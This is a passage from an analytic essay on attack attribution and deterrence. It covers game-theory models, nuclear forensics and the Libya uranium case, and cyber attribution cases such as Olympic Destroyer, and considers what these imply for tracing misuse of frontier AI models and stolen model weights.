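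Seeking more certainty can also lead to more attacks, even with only one possible attacker. Suppose that an alert occurs three quarters of the time when North Korea attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, the United States retaliates after two thirds of alerts, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, which it finds in a quarter of attacks. It retaliates whenever it finds the snippet. But an alert without the snippet is now more likely to be a false alarm, because a real attack might have contained it, so the United States retaliates after only a third of those alerts. North Korea now attacks at a third of its opportunities.

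The same could happen with an AI company's records. If investigators come to expect a matching entry in the company's logs, they may become less willing to act against a customer when there isn't one. That would benefit a customer who knows how to keep activity out of the logs.

### Imitation and advance commitments

An attacker can also direct suspicion at someone else. Baliga and colleagues extend the model so that one attacker can imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate actors that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. Ease of identification helps the imitator because signals pointing to an easily identified actor usually come from that actor's own attacks, so the defender blames that actor and doesn't look for an imitator. An actor with a rare AI capability and a recognisable style would be an attractive choice,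 provided that the imitator could copy the style and had a comparable capability.

In the model, an attacker who imitates another only wants to avoid retaliation, but real imitators may also want the retaliation to hit a particular victim. Baliga points out in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have reason to make a hack look Chinese.

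Baliga and colleagues prove that when the defender can commit to the best retaliation policy in advance, every attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often. That policy usually involves more retaliation after clear signals, but it can involve less after ambiguous ones, so the defender should not necessarily promise to retaliate after every suspicious signal.

In one of their examples, a defender faces a single attacker and sees a clear signal, an ambiguous signal, or a signal that suggests nothing happened. The clear signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while the ambiguous signal is equally likely either way. If the defender can't commit to a retaliation policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after both the clear and the ambiguous signals, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If it can commit, it retaliates three quarters of the time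 after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one, and attacks fall by half. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal doesn't deter attacks, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely. As deterrence succeeds, false alarms also make up a larger share of the remaining alerts, so automatic retaliation is more likely to hit an innocent actor.

Baliga and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Clarke and Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. They think the policy would punish too many innocent governments, because the location of a server is weak evidence of who ordered the attack. A rule that held an AI company's home government responsible for every attack using the company's model would have a similar flaw if the model had millions of users around the world.

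Commitment also changes which adversaries the defender should focus on. The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy focused mainly on Russia and China, which it considered the biggest threats. Baliga and colleagues would instead concentrate extra retaliation on the most deterrable adversaries, those whose attacks are easy to attribute or who are close to deciding against attacking. Additional threats are of little use against a government that will attack whatever happens. If the few actors with a frontier capability are also the most determined, making them easier to identify may do little to deter them.

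### Threats that attackers may not believe

All these results assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it knows who attacked. In the model, y is never negative, so the defender always benefits from punishing a known culprit. Baliga and colleagues chose this assumption to separate the effect of uncertain attribution from the older question of whether threats are credible. The Stimson Center (2025) sees cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve. If the defender in the example with two and ten attackers carried out only a fifth of its intended retaliation, capable actors would use 96% of their opportunities when there were ten of them and 89% when there were two. A smaller pool would then have almost no deterrent effect.

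*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a "blame game" in which an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. A vulnerable attacker loses something when the victim accuses it, perhaps because the victim can hit back or because exposure would damage the attacker's relations with other countries. An invulnerable attacker loses nothing, and accusing it leaves the victim worse off. In the game, an invulnerable attacker attacks every time, however good the victim's attribution is.

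A vulnerable attacker may hold back. If its victim won't accuse anyone on suspicion alone, the attacker is again deterred when G < p × C, where p is now the probability that the victim knows enough to blame it and C is its loss from blame. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 50, p must be above 0.2, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 would deter the attacker, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 would change nothing. If the gain is greater than the loss, even perfect attribution won't deter it. Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims seldom benefit from improving their attribution, and do better to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss.

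This conclusion depends partly on how the model defines invulnerability. An attacker can count as invulnerable because its attack is too sophisticated to trace, and invulnerability is fixed in the model. In reality, better forensics or a shorter list of suspects could make such an attacker vulnerable, a gain from attribution that the result leaves out. The conclusion is more convincing for an attacker that is invulnerable because nobody dares to punish it.

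Easier attribution can also leave a victim worse off. Edwards and colleagues assume that staying silent hurts a victim more when it knows who attacked, since the public will ask why it did nothing. If silence would hurt more than accusing, the victim accuses even an invulnerable attacker. The attack still happens, and the victim is also harmed by making an accusation that achieves nothing. If accusing would hurt more than silence, tolerating the attack is rational. They give the example of Syria. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel.

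Attackers may also be unsure how hard the defender could hit them. A government can't show off a secret software flaw, as it could a missile, without giving the victim a chance to repair it. In the working paper *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) study a defender that can only make unverifiable claims about its strength to a single attacker. They find no equilibrium in which the defender always tells the truth. If the attacker believed every claim, a weak defender would often want to claim strength, and a strong one would sometimes want to feign weakness.

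Partly truthful claims can still deter attackers, even when they know that some threats are bluffs. But the defender can also gain from claims that encourage attacks. More frequent attacks mean fewer mistaken retaliations, and the defender can attract attacks when it is best prepared for them. The published version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), keeps both results. A government that measured success only by the number of attacks would miss the benefits of encouraging them, though few governments could easily justify doing so to the public.

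### Certainty or severity?

A defender can raise an attacker's expected punishment by making punishment more likely or harsher. A shorter list of suspects mainly makes it more likely. If attackers simply weigh their gain against the expected punishment, only the product of likelihood and severity matters. Durlauf and Nagin use this to compare the two for ordinary crime, holding the expected sentence constant. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both give an expected sentence of one year.

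Criminals seem to respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier review by Nagin, calls certainty "vastly more powerful" and adds that even draconian punishments deter little when criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. A short list of possible attackers might also make punishment faster, since investigators have fewer suspects to examine.

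Formal models disagree about how the severity of retaliation affects deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate never increases attacks. A milder option can increase them, because the defender may be tempted to use it when unsure who attacked, and attackers know this. Their model leaves out other drawbacks of destructive weapons, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

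In the simplest game that Welburn and colleagues analyse, where the attacker knows the defender's strength, harsher punishment can have no effect on the attack rate at all. If the punishment is heavy enough and the evidence good enough, the attacker strikes with probability

f w / (d r + f w)

where d is the chance of an alert after an attack, f the chance of a false alarm, r the defender's benefit from correct retaliation and w its cost from a mistaken one. The cost of punishment to the attacker doesn't appear. Take made-up values of d = 0.9, f = 0.1, r = 0.5 and w = 1, which give an attack rate of 18%. Suppose that correct retaliation costs the attacker four times its gain and mistaken retaliation costs it twice its gain. Doubling the cost of correct retaliation leaves the attack rate at 18%, because the defender needs to retaliate less often to keep the attacker in check: after 14% of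 alerts, down from 29%. Halving the false alarm rate reduces attacks to 10%. The result is sensitive to the assumption that both sides know each other's payoffs and respond perfectly, which real governments and criminals do not.

The findings about crime support the five-step argument best when the attackers are criminals within reach of the police. A burglar who is caught faces arrest, a trial and probably a criminal record, even if the sentence is short. A hacker working for a foreign government can be named without being arrested, and can keep doing his job. Evidence about burglars is therefore of little use in predicting how he would respond to knowing he would be identified.

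These studies also concern *perceived* risk. Tyler notes that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, significantly affect how frequently they break rules. A secret list of capable actors may help investigators find the culprit afterwards, but it can't deter an actor who doesn't know he is on it.

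## What does the nuclear case show about weapons few can build?

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a dangerous capability that only a few actors have. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main obstacle to building them is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that powers the explosion, because producing it takes large industrial plants. If a short list of suspects can deter anonymous attacks, it should deter nuclear ones.

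The anonymous attack that has most worried US governments in recent decades is one in which a state secretly gives terrorists a nuclear bomb to set off in an enemy's city, then denies any involvement. No state has ever done this, so there is no record of whether investigators could trace such an attack. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) use evidence from conventional terrorism to argue that the victim would very probably identify both the terrorists and the state behind them. They conclude that leaders who understand this will not expect giving a bomb to terrorists to protect them from retaliation.

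### From the explosion to the terrorists

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013), Lieber and Press used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008 and found that it was much more likely to name a perpetrator for deadlier attacks.

| Attacks counted | Share with a named perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 0–4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, more than 100 deaths | 73% |
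| On the territory of the United States or a major ally, 10 or more deaths | 97% |

They explain the pattern by effort: the more people an attack kills, the more a government spends on finding the killers.

*The Sham of All Fears*, by Lieber and Press, gives the count behind the 97%, which is 36 of 37 attacks. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to almost 100%. The percentages also cover only attribution to a terrorist group, not to any state that may have sponsored it. They measure how often someone was blamed, so blaming the wrong group would count as a success.

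Terrorists often claim their attacks, which makes attribution easy. A reader of the same article asked how much of the record depends on such admissions. Press had already pointed out in the discussion that the United States firmly attributed the 11 September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them. That is one case, but the success rate for unclaimed attacks would be a better guide to a handoff, since a group protecting its sponsor might stay silent.

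A nuclear explosion would also destroy much of the evidence at the scene. Lieber and Press reply that the victim would use every resource it had, and that other countries would help, including adversaries anxious to clear their own names. Iran and Pakistan gave the United States intelligence after 9/11. An innocent government probably has a stronger motive to help when there are few suspects, because it is in much more danger as one of three than as one of a hundred. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, a review for the scholarly network H-Diplo, agrees that a nuclear attack would probably be easier to trace than a conventional one, because terrorists can get conventional equipment from many sources but a nuclear bomb from only a few.

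For deterrence, the exact rate may hardly matter. If a leader expects the harm from retaliation to be a hundred times the benefit of the attack, a 2% chance of retaliation is enough to deter him. The rate matters more to the victim, who has to decide whether to retaliate against a country that may be innocent.

### From the terrorists to their sponsor

Lieber and Press think finding the sponsor would be simple once the victim had identified the terrorists. A state would entrust a bomb only to an established group that had worked with it for years and could keep a secret. Few such groups have state sponsors, and most of those have only one. Pakistan, for example, would not entrust its survival to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, nor would Iran rely on Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan. In 2013 Lieber and Press counted six states that sponsored terrorists. Of these, only Pakistan had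 nuclear weapons or enough material for a bomb.

A list with only one suspect deserves suspicion. The formula L / (L + N − 1), where L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence and N is the number of equally likely suspects, gives that suspect a 100% probability of guilt before investigators have found anything. If the list omits the real source, the verdict will be wrong. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, names three leading suspects for the source of a terrorist bomb: Pakistan, Russia and North Korea. He includes North Korea because it might sell a weapon for cash, which would not require years of trust between buyer and seller. The list would be longer if the terrorists had built their own bomb from stolen material, because about two dozen countries had weapons-usable material when Litwak wrote. Reaching 95% certainty takes a likelihood ratio of 38 with three equally likely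 suspects, and 437 with 24.

Even if the bomb clearly came from one state, its leaders might not have ordered the attack. Another reader, commenting on *The Sham of All Fears*, suggested that a government could blame an expendable part of its security services, and noted that Pakistan had faced only limited punishment after US forces found Osama bin Laden there. Press replied with an imaginary briefing in which an adviser tells Iran's supreme leader to bomb Israel through Hezbollah and then blame a rogue commander. He predicted that the adviser would be hanged. His reply is a persuasive argument that a leader planning an attack could not count on the excuse working, but it is less helpful to a victim trying to work out afterwards whether a commander really had gone rogue.

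In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press expect identification to rely mostly on ordinary intelligence, such as phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. They credit these methods with the 97% rate. They want US officials to stop complaining about the gaps in laboratory forensics, because such complaints encourage enemies to think they could stay anonymous.

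Intelligence also produces false alarms. Litwak recounts that in 2009 the CIA intercepted a conversation suggesting that the Pakistani Taliban had acquired "nuclear devices". The report alarmed the whole US policy-making community but proved unfounded.

A short list of suspects also matters less when investigators rely on intelligence, because a direct source is equally useful however many suspects there are. If most successful attributions depended on such sources, the high attribution rates are evidence for good spying and determined investigation more than for the value of having few suspects.

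### What a laboratory can find out

Nuclear forensics traces material to its origin by measuring what it contains. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of an element with a particular atomic weight) that bomb-makers want. Enrichment raises this share, typically to around 90% for weapons. Uranium-236 barely exists in nature but forms in reactors, so finding it suggests somebody recycled reactor fuel. In plutonium, the proportions of the isotopes depend on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it.

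Impurities also give clues to a material's origin. Ore, processing chemicals and plant equipment leave traces of other elements, in patterns that differ between mines and factories. Purification removes many of these traces, so they are more informative in raw uranium than in finished weapons material.

Analysts can use radioactive decay to estimate when uranium was last purified. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years. Purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again at about 2.8 atoms a year for every million atoms of uranium-234. If a sample contains 56 thorium-230 atoms per million uranium-234 atoms, it was last purified about 20 years ago, which rules out any plant that opened only ten years ago. If the purification left some thorium behind, the sample will look older than it is.

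To trace the material to its owner, analysts must compare these measurements with a sample from the suspected source or with reliable records of what it produced. Press describes pessimists who point out that the "library" of foreign material is incomplete. Without a sample from a particular country, a laboratory can report that the material is consistent with what is known about that country's plants, or that it matches none of the samples from elsewhere. The second finding points to the country only by elimination, which fails if the material came from a source that nobody considered.

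An explosion makes attribution harder because it consumes some of the fuel, creates new isotopes and mixes the remains with soil and buildings. Analysts have to calculate from those remains what the bomb originally contained.

The United States set up a National Technical Nuclear Forensics Center in 2006. Ten years later, Litwak expected technical advances to make it increasingly possible to trace nuclear material, but warned that the government might still be unable to find its source after an attack. Nobody has had to trace a terrorist bomb, so the full process has never been tested in a real case. Litwak thinks the United States should publicise what it can do, because a capability that other governments don't know about cannot frighten them into guarding their stocks.

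### The uranium in Libya

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his secret weapons programmes. The items Libya surrendered included nearly two tons of uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants turn into gas and feed into centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said Libya had received one shipment in 2000 and another in 2001, according to the magazine Arms Control Today. The agency did not disclose where the shipments came from.

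In early 2005, the New York Times' *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea* reported that US intelligence agencies and government scientists had concluded "with near certainty" that North Korea sold uranium to Libya. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya* (2005) quotes an official who put the certainty at "90 percent or better". According to the newspaper, tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had ruled out Pakistan and other suspect countries, which the blog post interpreted as reasoning by elimination. The analysts would have had little need to argue that way if they'd had a sample of North Korean uranium hexafluoride.

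Laboratory staff also found a more direct clue, traces of plutonium on a storage container, and an Energy Department official confirmed that this was part of the evidence. The traces reportedly matched samples from Yongbyon, North Korea's reactor site. The Washington Times (2005) likewise reported that radioactive traces on the canisters came from Yongbyon. But a container can pick up plutonium in one country and be filled with uranium in another, so the match is better evidence of where the container had been than of who made its contents.

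Experts outside the government were not convinced. In *Not So Fast*, Wolfsthal thought the evidence about the supply network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, was credible, but called the link between Libya and North Korea "tenuous" based on public information. Arms Control Wonk's *Did the Bush Administration Lie to Allies about North Korea?* (2005) reports that the IAEA tried to reproduce the American result and found the evidence inconclusive.

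In March the dispute moved from who made the uranium to who sold it. *Misled on North Korea* (Linzer, 2005), a Washington Post report, cited two officials with detailed knowledge of the transaction who said the intelligence showed that North Korea had supplied the uranium to Pakistan, which had sold it to Libya. Malaysian police had already reported in 2004 that the 2001 shipment came from Pakistan. The Bush administration had told its Asian allies only that North Korea exported the material to Libya. That account made North Korea the supplier of a would-be nuclear state and left out Pakistan, an important US ally.

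The US government denied misleading anyone. *The Pakistan Connection*, published by freekorea.us, quotes a US embassy statement that the government had told allies the most likely source of the material that reached Libya through Khan's network. Later that month, Sanger and Broad (2005) reported in *Using Clues From Libya To Study a Nuclear Mystery* that Libya had handed over financial ledgers. American officials contended that one large payment in the ledgers went to North Korea, presumably for the uranium, which would make North Korea more than a distant supplier.

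Even if the laboratory was right about the uranium, the accusation could have been wrong. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that North Korea made the material, but think there is only an even chance that, if it did, it knew Libya was the buyer. The probability that North Korea knowingly supplied Libya is then 45%. Further tests on the uranium could raise the 90%, but analysts would need ledgers, shipping records and informants to revise the 50%. They would also need evidence beyond the uranium to tell whether Khan was acting for Pakistan's government or for himself.

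The accusation was also politically useful. *U.S. Asks China to Increase Pressure on North Korea* (Sanger and Broad, 2005) reports that the new evidence prompted President Bush to send an envoy to Beijing to ask China to press North Korea harder over its weapons. Even when there are few suspects, a government that wants to punish one and protect another may choose the reading of ambiguous evidence that suits it.

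### Retaliating for a stolen bomb

Lieber and Press assess deliberate handoffs, but theft may be a more likely route to nuclear terrorism. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts that no sane government would hand over a bomb, but argues that terrorists who steal material and build their own are the greater concern. It puts the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kilograms. By Litwak's figures, a bomb takes about 30 kilograms, or roughly one part in 46,000 of that stock. Leah adds that the supplier could be an individual such as Khan. In either case, the state that made the material may be easy to identify but not guilty of the attack.

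Some analysts would hold that state responsible anyway. Litwak describes a proposal for "expanded deterrence", under which the United States would blame the country of origin for any attack that used its material. This might lead governments to guard their stocks better. Political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that Pakistan would be unlikely to ignore another Khan if it expected to be punished for what he sold. Attribution would then support deterrence by denial, because governments that feared punishment would make theft harder.

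Opponents reply that such a threat gives a government a reason to hide a theft. The government might not warn others that material is missing, which would ruin the best chance of recovering it, and it might refuse to cooperate after a first explosion, when the urgent task is to prevent a second. Russia could also answer retaliation with its own nuclear weapons. Litwak therefore defends the existing US formula, which promises to hold supporters of nuclear terrorism "fully accountable" without saying how. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, similarly calls the prospects for deterrence through attribution uncertain and recommends a deliberately ambiguous policy.

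Ambiguity makes it easier to do nothing. The threat Bush first made in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, covered transfers to states as well as terrorists. The next year, his administration had to respond to a prototype reactor that North Korea had provided to Syria. It cited doubts about the intelligence and took no military action, and Israel bombed the site instead. The response would surely have been different if a nuclear attack had destroyed a city.

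Lieber and Press doubt that uncertainty about Iran's role would restrain Israel's leaders if Hezbollah exploded a nuclear bomb in Israel. They are probably right, but the example is an easy one because Hezbollah has one obvious sponsor. Leah cites the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that the United States would respond with overwhelming force. But the fear that Saddam Hussein might arm terrorists drove the invasion of Iraq, and he turned out to have no nuclear weapons to give them. Attacking on mistaken evidence shows resolve, but it also gives other countries less reason to stay innocent. As in the model of Baliga and colleagues, the threat of retaliation deters less if the victim might invade anyway.

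### Starting someone else's war

During the Cold War, American planners worried that an enemy might smuggle in a nuclear bomb. In 1946 a senator asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, what instrument could find one hidden in a city. Oppenheimer answered "a screwdriver", to open every crate. Litwak reports that US intelligence warned in 1950 that the Soviet Union might secretly set off bombs in American ports, and in 1968 that China might smuggle in a weapon to deter an American strike. The CIA never thought such attacks likely, and the available evidence does not show that Moscow or Beijing seriously considered them.

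In 1950 the Soviet Union was the only hostile country with the bomb, so it would have been the only obvious suspect if a nuclear bomb had exploded in an American port. That should have deterred the Soviet Union, but it would also have tempted anyone else who acquired a bomb and wanted the two superpowers to fight. Strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off, for example with an anonymous strike. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, discussed the possibility in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. The third country might hope to gain from its rivals' destruction, or it might be losing a war of its own and want a superpower to intervene.

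The spread of nuclear weapons made this more plausible. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and each new nuclear state was another possible instigator. Each was also another possible suspect, which should have made the superpowers slower to blame each other. But a leader with minutes to decide may not consider the new suspects. Most suspicion initially falls on the familiar enemy, just as an aggressive attacker provides cover for quieter ones in the model of Baliga and colleagues.

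Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, traced much of the danger of accidental war to the advantage of acting quickly. If each side expects to lose its missiles unless it fires first, an unexplained explosion can start a war before anyone has examined the debris. If both sides can absorb an attack and still retaliate, they can wait and investigate. On this view, missiles that survive a first strike do more to prevent a catalytic war than faster forensics does. This loosely fits the history, since Litwak notes that concern about smuggled bombs faded once both superpowers had such forces in the 1960s. Anonymous AI-enabled attacks between great powers create the same pressure to act before investigating.

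### Enriched uranium and model weights

The strongest parallel between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is that both need scarce inputs. Making fissile material takes reactors or enrichment plants, and training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are hard to hide, and chip sales leave records, so outsiders can draw up a reasonable list of who could have trained such a model. That list is less reliable than a list of who could have made fissile material, because the same chips have ordinary commercial uses and no international inspectorate checks what each data centre is doing.

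States have run nearly all nuclear weapons programmes, so weapons-grade material points towards a government. Private companies, however, train most frontier AI models and sell access to them. If investigators tied an attack to a hacking model that a government had trained in its own guarded facility and never shared, the evidence would point to that government. If they tied it to a commercial model, the evidence would point only to a company with a very large number of customers.

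The parallel is much weaker for theft. If someone steals 30 kilograms of uranium, enough for one bomb, the owner has some chance of noticing the loss before the bomb goes off. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals untouched. The copying may show up in network logs, but if the developer misses it there, a later stocktake will not reveal it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief can also copy the weights again for others, so one theft could supply any number of attackers.

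A stolen model also leaves less evidence after an attack. Nuclear debris contains remnants of the bomb's fuel, but a computer intrusion leaves code and commands that the model wrote and no part of the model. The style of the code may suggest which model wrote it, but the developer's copy and a thief's copy write in the same style. Further training by the thief could make even that style harder to recognize. Investigators can also date uranium by the thorium that builds up in it, which can rule out suspects, but the code contains nothing comparable.

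Reference samples are easier to get from commercial AI models than from foreign nuclear programs. The United States cannot order a sample of North Korean uranium, but investigators can ask a commercial model to write thousands of programs and study them. They would have no such samples from a secret government model. If an intrusion matched no known system, they would be tempted to name whichever state seemed capable of building an unknown one. That argument would be weaker than the one about Libya's uranium, which at least had a plutonium trace to support it.

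Lieber and Press's reasoning from terrorists to their sponsor is also weaker for AI. A state with a few bombs would choose their recipients very carefully, whereas a state that passes on model weights keeps its own copy and can more plausibly claim that they were stolen. The recipients might also have got a similar model elsewhere, so having one would be weak evidence of who supports them. Most computer intrusions kill nobody, and only 40% of terrorist attacks with fewer than five deaths were attributed. That rate can't be applied directly to hacking, but if investigators' effort rises with the death toll, few intrusions would prompt a search close to the one that would follow a nuclear explosion.

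Nuclear weapons have also spread unusually slowly. Eight decades after the first test, nine states have them, partly because each state needed its own supply of fissile material. Anthropic, by contrast, expected many companies to match its restricted model within 6 to 12 months, and a single leak of the model's weights could give thousands more actors the capability in a day.

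## What does cyber attribution show about tools many can use?

Hacking shows what happens after a dangerous capability has spread. Governments, criminal gangs, political activists and teenagers all break into computers, often with the same software, and beginners can download tools that experts wrote. Investigators therefore lack the short list of suspects they would have after a nuclear explosion. They still identify the people behind many large intrusions, but very few of those behind small ones.

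### How analysts identify an intruder

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or abandon at a dead end such as a faked internet address. Logs and code can often show how an intruder got in but rarely reveal a motive, so analysts usually become less certain as they get closer to naming a sponsor. The quality of attribution also depends on how much time investigators have, how skilled they are, and how careful the adversary is.

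Analysts often start with infrastructure, the servers and domain names that the intruder used to send commands and collect stolen files. Hackers tend to reuse these to save money and effort, so one server can link a new intrusion to an old one. The hosting company may have registration records and logs if the intruder rented the server, but if he hijacked it, as George did with Karen's computer in Arkansas, the owner may know nothing about him.

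Programmers reuse code, and rare code shared by two programs is much better evidence that they have the same author than common code is. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two programs shared modules that were not widely available.

Analysts also look for habits, which they call tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A group might always email junior employees first, take over their computers with remote desktop software, and then install the same program. Security companies use such patterns to sort intrusions into named groups, though two companies may differ on which intrusions belong to a group.

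Working hours can suggest where hackers live. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American organisations. According to the indictment, the hackers set their servers to go quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone. Rid and Buchanan add that hackers can easily fake such patterns, and that analysts mostly use them to support a hypothesis they already have.

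Language can also be faked. A spying program called Careto contained Spanish slang that researchers thought a foreigner was unlikely to know, but an imitator could have looked it up. The choice of target is harder to fake, since the attacker presumably wants what he steals. Theft of credit card numbers suggests criminals, while theft of military plans suggests an intelligence service. Another program, which researchers exposed in 2014, searched infected computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

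Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' carelessness. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect a hacker who called himself "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. Chen had an online photo album with a folder named "office". Details in the pictures, including military hats, led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The photos helped connect an operator to a sponsor, which code alone can seldom do. *Wave your false flags!*, a 2016 paper on deception in targeted attacks, lists mistakes and luck among the things attribution relies on, along with technical indicators and overlaps between cases.

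Governments can add secret intelligence to technical evidence. In 1998 US officials discovered a long series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, later known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators examined the affected computers and used intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence.

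They are also wary of formulas, because mathematical precision can hide a lack of insight. That is a fair objection to putting numbers on likelihood ratios in real cases, since nobody knows exactly how many innocent groups work Shanghai office hours. The arithmetic still helps show which clues lose value when a tool spreads.

Investigators can still tell apart attackers who use the same tool if the rest of their operations differ, as happened in 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that came from the US National Security Agency. Within eleven weeks two attackers had built it into separate worms, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, that did damage around the world. Anyone could have downloaded EternalBlue, so it was no help in telling the attackers apart. Yet within eight months of each attack the United States had blamed North Korea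 for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. WannaCry shared other code with earlier North Korean malware, and NotPetya had spread through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software.

### Two cases in which the clues misled

Analysts sometimes disagree about whether an attack took place. When a worm got into US war planning materials in 2008, some suspected Russian foreign intelligence. Others thought the worm was so unsophisticated that it might have arrived without malicious intent, according to The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*.

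In February 1998, three teenagers began breaking into unclassified US military computers, in a series of intrusions the US government called Solar Sunrise. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, which had an obvious motive. The FBI then traced the intruders using internet providers' records and court-approved monitoring, and by the end of the month agents were searching the homes of two California high school students. Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old Israeli, had been coaching them.

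Both clues that pointed to Iraq were weak. Hackers probe military networks all year round, so some intrusions will coincide with any crisis. The attack only passed through the Emirati provider, and attackers can route their traffic through providers anywhere in the world. The teenagers had also used a publicly known flaw that anyone could have exploited. The investigators corrected the mistake before the United States retaliated against anyone because they kept tracing the intrusions until they identified the teenagers.

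The teenagers had not tried to frame Iraq, but other hackers do plant evidence. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, describes attackers who targeted Peru's military and government with malware signed with the same digital certificate as Stuxnet. Researchers could think of no reason to use that certificate except to make people blame Stuxnet's creators.

Russian military intelligence, the GRU, made a much more careful attempt at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website, Wi-Fi and ticketing systems. Parts of its code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea was an obvious suspect in an attack on South Korea. Other companies noticed similarities to Chinese groups' malware.

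The strongest clue seemed to be the Rich header, a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools automatically add to a program. It records which versions of the tools built the program. Olympic Destroyer's header exactly matched that of a known Lazarus program. But researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header didn't fit the rest of the file. It indicated a version of the tools from the 1990s, while the program contained features that only a much later version could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into Olympic Destroyer.

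The forged header showed that the match was deliberate, but it did not identify the forger. To do that, analysts at another company, FireEye, set the malware aside and studied the booby-trapped documents that the attackers had emailed to victims beforehand. They found similar documents aimed at Ukrainian organisations and traced the servers behind them to a domain used in the 2016 hacking of US state election systems. In July 2018 a US indictment attributed that hacking to GRU officers. Russia also had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had banned its national team over doping.

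The GRU's imitation covered the malware but not the servers, and investigators exposed it using evidence the attackers had not thought to forge. An attacker who also copied the servers, emails and targets would be much harder to catch, although each additional forgery takes work and may contain a mistake. Secret intelligence also offered a way around the forgery. About two weeks after the ceremony, unnamed US officials told The Washington Post that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean.

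### How often does anyone get caught?

Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that US authorities took action against the attacker in about 0.3% of reported cybercrimes. By comparison, the police cleared about 46% of violent crimes and 18% of property crimes. Third Way thought the true rate for cybercrime might be nearer 0.05%, since many victims never report it.

With a 0.3% chance of arrest, the threat of punishment does almost nothing to deter a single crime. A hacker who expects to make $10,000 from an attack would hold back only if getting caught would cost him more than $3.3 million. But a career criminal commits many crimes, and if each carries an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest over 500 crimes is about 78%. This holds only if he lives somewhere the police can reach him, and Lohn notes that cybercriminals are often in countries that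 protect them from punishment.

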